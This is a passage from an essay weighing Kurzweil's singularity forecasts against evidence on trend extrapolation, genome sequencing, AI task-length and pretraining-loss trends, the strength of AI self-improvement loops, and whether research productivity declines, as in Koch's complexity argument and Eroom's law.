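As a check, he counted American patents per head, which peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), they had fallen by half by 1985 but were back to 75 per cent of the peak rate by 1999, a recovery one would not expect near the end of a bell curve. A much larger count also contradicts his finding. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, and found that American innovations per head had risen steadily for two centuries while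 those of several European countries had stagnated. They stopped at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet cover later innovations fully. But its editors may also describe the inventions of the 1990s in finer detail than those of the 1890s, in which case some of the rise comes from the same effect as in the village.

Huebner's peak in 1873 is no more reliable than Kurzweil's straight line, because both depend on what an editor thought worth listing. But Huebner published his method and named its weaknesses, so Horgan was unfair to write in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* that Huebner sounded "as kooky as Kurzweil".

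### Exponential on one scale, linear on another

Even with perfect records, the shape of a curve depends on the measurement scale. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, applies this to intelligence. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a test, their scores grow exponentially. If the examiners instead report the base-2 logarithm of each score, the machines get 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and growth is linear.

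The first scale is the natural one for transistors, because a chip with sixteen transistors has sixteen times as many as a chip with one. It is much less clear what would make one mind sixteen times as intelligent as another. Walsh calls his point a quibble and assumes that some reasonable scale exists, but the point matters for anyone who infers explosive growth in intelligence from explosive growth in computing power, since a thousandfold increase in computing might improve what a machine can do by a lot or a little.

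The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that scientific progress has been roughly linear, although the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially. Chollet (2012) argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that physicists did not understand the world fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, he writes, but algorithms were only a few times better. He dismisses patent counts because he thinks they measure how many people work in a field, and this objection also applies to Huebner's check.

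Chollet simulates a field with a hundred possible discoveries, each of which has a random importance and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, all with the same amount of effort available, and each picks the most valuable set of discoveries remaining. On average, the first contributes 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Keeping progress steady would then require exponentially more researchers.

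The simulation shows how progress can stay steady while effort rises, but not that this has happened in science. Chollet chose the random values because he had no data, and he notes that with an unlimited supply of discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort. Walsh's objection also applies to Chollet's claim that progress is linear. Saying that physics advanced about as much in one half-century as in the next requires a unit of understanding, and Chollet offers only an expert's impression. Economists who study whether research is becoming less productive have the same problem, and much of their debate is about which metric to use, according to an OECD essay.

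### The Human Genome Project

Kurzweil's argument is much stronger for the Human Genome Project, which started in 1990. At its initial speed of one ten-thousandth of the genome a year, the project would have taken 10,000 years. But if the amount sequenced each year doubles, the total after n years is 2ⁿ − 1 ten-thousandths. That is 1.3 per cent after seven years and 82 per cent after thirteen, with the rest following a few months later.

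Kurzweil likes to recall that halfway through the Human Genome Project, when about 1 per cent was done, critics thought it would take centuries more. At seven years for each 1 per cent, the rest would indeed have taken almost 700 years. He answered that 1 per cent is only seven doublings from 100 per cent, since 1 doubled seven times is 128. The researchers announced in 2003, thirteen years after they began, that they had finished.

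The forecast worked because the goal could be counted. The genome has about three billion letters, so everyone knew how much remained, and machines that read letters faster cut the remaining time in proportion. But some letters were harder to read than others, and the 2003 sequence left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches. Researchers did not publish a complete sequence until 2022.

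Sequencing kept getting cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $30,000 in 2010 and $500 in 2022. On average, the cost halved roughly every fourteen months over those two decades. By 2024, Ultima Genomics was advertising a genome for $100.

Medicine did not advance as quickly. In 2010, when sequencing was about 3,000 times cheaper than in 2001, Horgan cited reports in the *New York Times* that the genome had so far brought patients little or no benefit. According to one, geneticists were "almost back to square one" in looking for the causes of common diseases.

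His observation was accurate, but the benefits did come later. In late 2023, British and then American regulators approved Casgevy, the first medicine based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease. Scientists had known since 1956 which change in the blood protein haemoglobin causes the disease, so the delay was not due to difficulty reading the faulty gene. Casgevy makes patients produce the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth, without repairing the faulty gene. It does this by disabling a genetic switch that researchers found in 2007 and 2008 by comparing many people's DNA. The genome project helped, but doctors also needed a way to edit cells and years of clinical trials. The treatment went on sale in the United States at $2.2 million per patient.

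In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disorder using a gene-editing drug they had designed for him in about six months, far faster than most drugs are developed. But common diseases such as Alzheimer's usually involve many genes and a person's surroundings and habits, so correcting one letter of DNA will not cure them.

Kurzweil could reply that medicine in 2010 was where the genome project had been in 1997, 1 per cent complete and about to speed up. Anyone could check the genome figure by counting the letters sequenced. But nobody knows how much knowledge a cure for Alzheimer's requires, so researchers can't tell whether they have 1 per cent of it or how many doublings remain.

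One of Kurzweil's own forecasts shows how hard it can be to judge whether a prediction came true. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene, and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. None were available by 2013. In 2021 American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss, but it works mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil's forecast was much closer than Watson's if semaglutide counts as such a drug; otherwise, neither prediction has come true yet.

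A forecast that extends the falling cost of sequencing may be wrong about when the decline will stop, but others can check it against actual prices. Using the same curve to predict the end of a disease also requires showing how much cheaper genomes help in finding a cure. For Kurzweil's forecast of longer healthy lives, the most direct figure to extend is healthy life expectancy. Worldwide, it grew by about three or four months a year between 2000 and 2019, while the cost of sequencing fell more than ten-thousandfold.

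## How well trend extrapolation has predicted technology

Forecasters can test extrapolation by hindcasting, in which they predict the later part of a record from the earlier part alone and compare the prediction with what happened. Prices suit this test well because many price records go back decades and nobody disputes the unit.

### Tests on old prices

In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues published the best-known comparison of forecasting rules, testing six of them on the cost records of 62 technologies. One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright had found that pattern in aircraft factories in the 1930s.

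Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, according to a summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law overestimated costs, the other usually did too.

Moore's law and Wright's law give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose total output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the price by 20 per cent. The price then falls by about 7 per cent every year, and a forecaster with only the price record cannot tell which law applies. If output growth slows, the price keeps falling at the same rate under Moore's law but falls more slowly under Wright's law. If Wright's law describes computing better, Kurzweil's price trend depends on customers continuing to buy ever more computing.

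Extrapolation has sometimes underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 test in which researchers forecast the costs of six energy technologies, both by asking experts and by using Moore's and Wright's laws. Every method tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did. In another test, researchers fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors up to 2014, and all the counts from the next four years fell within the predicted range.

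These tests probably make extrapolation look more accurate than it is, though. Long price records exist mainly for products that stayed in production, so the tests largely leave out technologies that failed early. Four years is also short compared with the forty between Kurzweil's 2005 book and the singularity he forecast for 2045.

### How quickly the range widens

Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much less reliable a forecast becomes as it reaches further ahead. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), they applied the following model to 53 technologies:

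yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and nₜ is a random shock. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the cost keeps falling from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

A forecast made τ years ahead can go wrong because of the shocks still to come, or because the forecaster has misjudged the drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past yearly changes, and any mistake in that average recurs in each future year. If K is the typical size of a shock, the variance of the forecast error is

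K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the drift. The second term grows with the square of the forecast horizon, so it is small in short forecasts but dominates in long ones.

A hypothetical product costs $100 today, and its cost has fallen by roughly 10 per cent a year for thirty years. In logarithmic terms, the average fall is 0.10 a year, with typical shocks of 0.15.

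| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 per cent range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | $30 to $123 | 4 |
| 15 | $22 | $5.50 to $90 | 16 |
| 30 | $5 | $0.51 to $49 | 95 |

With only ten years of past data, the thirty-year range would run from $0.20 to $125, and the forecaster could not rule out a price rise. Farmer and Lafond's full model allows a shock in one year to carry over into the next, which widens the ranges further.

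Kurzweil's hardware forecasts hold up better under this model than one might expect, because a given error in price shifts the date less when the trend is steeper. A tenfold error in the price of the invented product corresponds to 23 years of progress. Computing power per dollar has been doubling about every sixteen months, so a tenfold error there corresponds to less than four and a half years, and a hundredfold error to less than nine.

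However, the model assumes that the drift never changes. It sets no ceiling on improvement, so it cannot predict an S-curve, and the ranges in the table would be too narrow if the technology were approaching a ceiling. The model also covers only costs, whereas most of Kurzweil's dated predictions concern what people would do with cheaper computers.

### Kurzweil's graded predictions

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, taken from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (only a year or two late), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent, the figure his admirers usually cite.

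Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade the same book's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Their grades for the 2009 predictions, published in 2013, were split roughly evenly between right and wrong. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers took part, and more than half of their grades were outright "false".

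The volunteers are the better judges, since they had no stake in the result and Armstrong found many of them on LessWrong, an online forum where people take the singularity seriously. Even so, a percentage of correct predictions means little unless we know how hard the predictions were to make. Neither Kurzweil nor Armstrong compared the score with how well other well-informed people would have done in 1999.

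Kurzweil expected people to create most text by dictation by 2009 and to use paper books rarely by 2019. Computers did become much faster and cheaper, roughly as he forecast, but people went on typing and buying paper books. The twenty-year predictions also did worse than the ten-year ones, as one would expect if errors accumulate, although two sets of predictions from one book are weak evidence.

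### The length of tasks that AI can complete

AI forecasters extrapolate more recent trends. One of the most widely used comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its staff give models software tasks and time skilled people on the same tasks. They then fit a curve to find each model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. These are some of METR's estimates, as reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

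| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Had it doubled every seven months from GPT-4's four minutes, it would have reached just over two hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but this is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Lee therefore doubts that anyone can tell whether progress sped up in early 2026. But even 5 hours is more than double the seven-month trend.

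Epoch AI, a research group, fitted several curve shapes to four measures of AI capability. It found that progress on three of them accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A straight line fitted the fourth measure best. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not recently been training their models for those conditions.

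In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too tidy, because a computer can score them automatically, they involve nobody else, and mistakes seldom have consequences. He adds that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that the 16-hour horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos, is for 50 per cent success and covers only software. METR itself reports in its *Notes* that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular automated test.

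These problems lower the level of the curve more than its slope. If the benchmark always made tasks ten times too easy, the true horizon would be shorter but would double just as often. The trend would overstate the rate of progress only if the exaggeration grew over time.

The technology writer Ramez Naam believes that it does grow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At OpenAI, models completed 80 per cent of tasks that would take a person about sixteen minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous and impossible tasks. At Google, the equivalent task length was about nine minutes. The horizons that forecasters infer from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR uses the times of programmers new to a project, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert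 who knows it. Allowing for that would reduce the gap at OpenAI to about threefold.

Naam's more important finding is that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short record, and researchers choose which tasks to give the models. If they give better models harder tasks, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even as the models improve.

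### The break in OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a longer record. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

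OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40 to 47 per cent. Few people would have guessed from those percentages how much more the later model could do, and OpenAI admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

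METR researchers fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) sees this record as evidence against the belief that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

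The sevenfold figure is high partly because it is measured against a slow period. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He also reports a concern that the figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it may have hidden some progress in the slow years, but it does not explain a break in the trend in 2026.

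OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those slow years because the company was training them in other ways. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes a similar record for Anthropic, explains that loss does not measure these gains. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores only 137. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have underestimated the progress of 2024 and 2025, and then missed the sudden fall in loss in 2026.

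Whether the new pace will last depends on its cause. OpenAI credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation to a smaller extent. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the break came from a backlog of research that OpenAI can apply only once. The loss also has a floor, since no model can predict every token with certainty, but nobody knows how low that floor is. As models approach it, the curve will flatten, even if small reductions in loss still bring large gains in ability.

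### Chip sales and the demand for computing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster after this growth had slowed, so a forecaster who assumed that the two trends must move together would have been wrong.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year still means a doubling every nine months. That is faster than computing power per dollar has been improving, and the difference comes from buyers spending more. The economist John Quiggin thinks the future of AI depends on whether they keep doing so. If the price of computing halves, customers have to buy twice as much for spending to stay the same. If they buy less than that, companies may not earn enough to pay for their data centres. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) observes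 that information technology has kept a broadly constant share of the economy for decades, which puts it close to the boundary between rising and falling spending. He expects AI either to grow until it takes over the economy or to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, while leaving most others largely unaffected. He finds the second a little more plausible but says no one can tell. Under Wright's law, weak demand would also slow the fall in prices by slowing production.

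*The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years away. Quiggin had sketched this argument in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, and he reposted the review in October 2026. The review pointed out that fast progress in computing had not spread to the rest of life. Downloading a shelf of books took minutes, but his printed copy of Kurzweil's book still took six weeks to reach him from America, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day. That criticism has held up, and it fits Kurzweil's failed predictions about dictation and paper books. The review was less useful on hardware. It noted that the industry had plans for only perhaps a further hundredfold increase in computing power, but by Kurzweil's figures the gain per dollar had far exceeded that by 2024. An argument from 2005 also cannot settle whether superhuman AI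 is twenty years away in 2026.

### Would self-improvement sustain itself?

Whatever happens to spending, AI progress could speed up if AI does more of the research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay the economist Noah Smith published on his blog in September 2026, Naam concluded that this self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

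In a simple model, each gain in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further gain r times as large, so the gains add up to 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. This total grows without limit if r is at least 1, and equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and self-improvement adds only 11 to 25 per cent to any gain that people make by other means.

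Naam's case rests partly on how little research AI could do alone. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. If failures were independent and went uncorrected, a model would complete all 32 such tasks in a working day less than 1 per cent of the time. But models can notice and repair their own mistakes. If errors multiplied in this way, METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 completes half of METR's 12-hour tasks would be impossible. Naam also cites Anthropic's data, in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completed none entirely alone.

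His other premises are that each increase in AI capability will speed up research by less than the one before, and that further progress will need exponentially more computing and money. He also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating, as Smith recounts in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, which supports his view that returns are diminishing.

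METR's next report was evidence against the claim that nothing had accelerated. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR staff spent months studying Anthropic from the inside and concluded in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They ruled out that faster growth in training computation had caused the late-2025 acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had some of the key evidence removed from the published version. Naam replies that part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and adds that Garicano and Imas attribute much of it to higher spending.

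Even if METR is right, a doubling of pace does not mean that the loop sustains itself. METR estimated how much faster research goes with today's AI, whereas Naam's threshold depends on whether the next improvement leads to another at least as large. A loop with an r below 1 can still speed up research substantially while people add more computing power and ideas from outside.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a different reason to doubt Naam. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem within three years. OpenAI similarly thinks a burst of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, but concedes that the field relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A new training method may need an expensive trial run before anyone knows whether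 it works, while a model can check a proof in minutes.

### Forecasters who had expected less

METR's report surprised some of the people best placed to predict its findings. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Experts interviewed for *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon.

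Forecasters with excellent records underestimated AI progress in a 2022 tournament, giving AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. By contrast, Williams, who is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, notes that a scenario the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 for the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

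Kokotajlo later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of runaway self-improvement, and people now disagree about whether events are ahead of it or behind it. Mowshowitz thinks they are several months ahead, because AI is already speeding up research about twofold. Naam thinks they are far behind, because the task lengths in the scenario are more than 100 times those he finds in real research. Both can be right, since AI may speed up a laboratory by doing thousands of short tasks long before it can manage a long project alone.

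A hundredfold shortfall is only about seven doublings. AI would make it up in about four years if the length of the tasks it can complete doubled every seven months, and in about two years if it doubled every three and a half months. It would take longer if the tasks that AI can complete in real research are lengthening more slowly than either rate, as Naam's four months of data suggest.

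## Whether discovery gets harder as knowledge grows

Naam doubts that AI can keep improving itself, partly because he expects each advance to be harder than the last. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a similar argument against Kurzweil in 2011, mainly about the brain. If they are right, progress in biology may be slow even as computers get faster, because the questions also get harder.

### Allen and Greaves's argument

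Allen and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) divides their argument into roughly the following premises.

1. A singularity by 2045 requires human-level AI, and that requires new software as well as faster hardware.
2. Programmers can get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
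3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require neuroscience to speed up enormously, but discoveries there come irregularly and show no exponential trend.
4. Copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, so it depends on the same slow science.
5. AI research is far from building a mind from scratch and is not improving exponentially either.
6. Therefore human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

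Allen and Greaves supported the fourth step with an analogy that also appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because it leaves out how the parts work together.

Recent progress in AI has undermined the fifth premise, so the argument now counts mainly against Kurzweil's forecasts of uploading and the merger. But AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves measured neither how fast neuroscience was progressing nor how far it had to go. Slow progress and a long way to go do not by themselves imply that researchers will miss a particular date.

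Allen and Greaves expect progress to stay slow because of the complexity brake. They argue that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to make their theories more complicated. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

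A year earlier, The NESS (2010), a New England sceptics' society, had published a version of the argument with numbers, offered only as an illustration. If each 1 per cent improvement takes ten times as much work as the one before, and researchers' tools double in power every year, each improvement takes about 3.3 years, the time the tools need to become ten times as powerful. Progress is then steady even though the tools improve exponentially, and a hundred such steps take about 330 years. If each step is only twice as hard as the last, a hundred steps take about a century. Kurzweil's critics therefore have to show both that difficulty rises and how fast it rises.

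### Why research might get harder

The brake could be any of three effects, and they respond differently to more researchers or better computers.

Scientists may make the easy discoveries first, as in Chollet's simulation, and leave less and less for later scientists to find. But new instruments can make more discoveries possible. Cheap sequencing, for example, let geneticists make comparisons that had been impossible, including the ones that led to Casgevy.

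Researchers may also have to learn more before they can contribute. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) found that American inventors were getting older at their first patent, specialising more and working in larger teams. As knowledge grows, people can also lose track of what they have already found. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier without the website's editor knowing.

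The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. In *Modular Biological Complexity*, a 2012 article in *Science*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the brain research institute Allen had founded, tried to calculate how much faster.

### Koch's calculation

Koch was answering predictions that computers would soon simulate a whole human brain, and that people would then understand it, eliminate disease and upload themselves. He argued that to understand a living system completely, scientists must examine a large fraction of its interactions, by experiment or by computer. He estimated the work using the Bell number, which counts the ways of sorting a set of parts into groups.

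Three proteins, A, B and C, can form five arrangements. All three may act separately or together, or any one may act alone while the other two form a pair. The list quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of parts grows.

| Parts | Possible pairs | Possible arrangements into groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 52 |
| 10 | 45 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 190 | About 52 trillion |
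| 1,000 | 499,500 | A number with 1,928 digits |

The sending side of a synapse contains about a thousand different proteins. Koch calculated that testing all their arrangements would take about 2,000 years, even if the technology became ten times faster every year. Each year's speedup removes one digit from the remaining work, so the number of years needed is roughly the number of digits in the number of arrangements. He calculated that it would take about 10 million years for the 2 million neurons in a mouse's visual cortex.

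Kurzweil usually responds to large numbers by saying that exponential growth will soon reach them. Koch allows for growth much faster than any in computing and still gets an impossibly distant date. But he assumes that researchers must test every arrangement, which they seldom need to do. For *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Michael Costanzo and colleagues (2016) made more than 23 million strains of yeast, each with mutations in two genes. They found roughly 900,000 interactions, so about 96 per cent of the combinations showed none.

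The evidence on three-gene interactions is less reassuring. Elena Kuzmin and colleagues (2018) tested a sample of triple mutants in *Systematic analysis of complex genetic interactions* and estimated that yeast has about a hundred times as many three-gene interactions as two-gene ones. Yeast's roughly 6,000 genes can form about 2,000 times as many triples as pairs, so the number of interactions grows much less than the number of possible combinations, which Koch counted.

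Koch suggested a way to reduce this complexity. Electronic engineers group components into modules and can then treat each module as a single part. Twelve parts have 4,213,597 possible arrangements, but if they form three independent modules of four parts, a researcher has to examine only 15 arrangements within each module and 5 among the modules, for a total of 50. But Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* notes that nobody is sure how to divide the brain into modules. Koch's figure of 2,000 years is thus the time needed to study a synapse with no knowledge of its organisation, and much of biology consists of finding that organisation.

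### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves in the same magazine within a week or so. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only his 2001 essay.

Kurzweil also defended the law of accelerating returns as a law, after Allen and Greaves had written that such laws "work until they don't". He compared it to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one gas particle but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. He thinks the same is true of individual inventors and technology as a whole. The comparison explains why an average over many projects may be smooth, but not why it should grow exponentially, since the average will slow down just as smoothly if every project gets harder.

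On software, Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a thousandfold improvement and better algorithms for a further 43,000-fold. This is good evidence that software can improve as fast as hardware, at least on a problem that programmers already knew how to solve, but Allen and Greaves were worried about software that nobody yet knew how to write.

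Kurzweil's reply about the brain is closer to Koch's modules. In the extracts in alfin2200's *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He expected researchers to work out how each type of neuron behaves and how the functional modules connect, then use the principles to design AI. He thought this was manageable because the brain's outer layers repeat a similar pattern-recognising circuit about a billion times, and because the genome is too small to specify every connection separately. He added that much of AI had already advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, and AI's progress over the following fifteen years supported his view.

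The blog itself objects that Kurzweil seems to infer that all future problems can be solved because people solved past ones. This is a little unfair, since he gave specific reasons to think the brain is repetitive. But repetition helps only if researchers can find and understand the repeating circuit, and he did not show that they would do so at an exponential rate.

### The effort behind a steady trend

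Economists have measured what Allen and Greaves left unmeasured. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) split progress into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an effective number of researchers. If a technology improves at a constant rate while research effort rises, research productivity must be falling.

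Moore's law is the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" It held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as at the start to keep up the pace. The paper also found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole had halved about every thirteen years since the 1930s.

The result depends on treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold, so if progress is measured by transistors added to a chip, each researcher in 2014 was well over a hundred thousand times as productive as one in 1971. Doublings are the right unit for judging Kurzweil, though, because his forecasts require a certain number of them by a certain date.

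Both sides can find support in the history of computer chips. Moore's law continued for decades even though each doubling became harder, so a complexity brake need not stop an exponential trend. But Kurzweil expected growing investment to shorten the doubling time, and an 18-fold increase in chip research effort only kept it from lengthening.

Such increases become harder to pay for. If the research effort needed to keep chips on trend continued to grow at the same rate, it would rise another eightfold from 2014 to 2045. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would become only 2.5 times as large in that period, so chip research would need more than three times its 2014 share of the economy.

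### New drugs per dollar

Pharmaceutical companies also spent more on research, but each dollar produced far less. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They called the pattern "Eroom's law", reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

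For sixty years, the tools of drug research improved exponentially while the results per dollar got exponentially worse. Scannell and colleagues noted that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that a chemist could make about 800 times as many compounds a year. The decline in results despite better tools is awkward for Kurzweil's belief that biology will advance at the pace of information technology once it becomes one.

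The complexity of biology was only one possible cause. Scannell and colleagues put much of the blame on what they called the "better than the Beatles" problem: a new drug has to improve on every good drug already on the market, many of which are now cheap. They also blamed regulators who demand more evidence of safety after each scandal, and companies that spent too freely. Another possible cause, and the closest to the brake that Koch described, was the industry's habit of screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein. A molecule may work on that protein in a dish but do nothing for a patient, whose disease involves many other proteins.

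Eroom's law held until about 2010. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that output per dollar then stopped falling and rose modestly. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Part of the recovery came from companies turning to rare diseases, so the average new drug may help fewer people. Better knowledge of biology also contributed. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical trials if human genetics linked its target to the disease.

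Eroom's law held for sixty years and then stopped, so critics should be as careful about extending it as Kurzweil should be about extending Moore's law. But the recovery has been slow compared with progress in sequencing. Since 2010, the number of new drugs per dollar has come nowhere near doubling every year or two.

### Diminishing returns and self-improvement

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the findings on research productivity to argue against an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas for improving AI will become harder to find, as they did for chips, so smarter systems may need their extra ability just to keep progress from slowing. He adds that growth rarely accelerates for long, and that predicting sustained acceleration requires unusually strong evidence.

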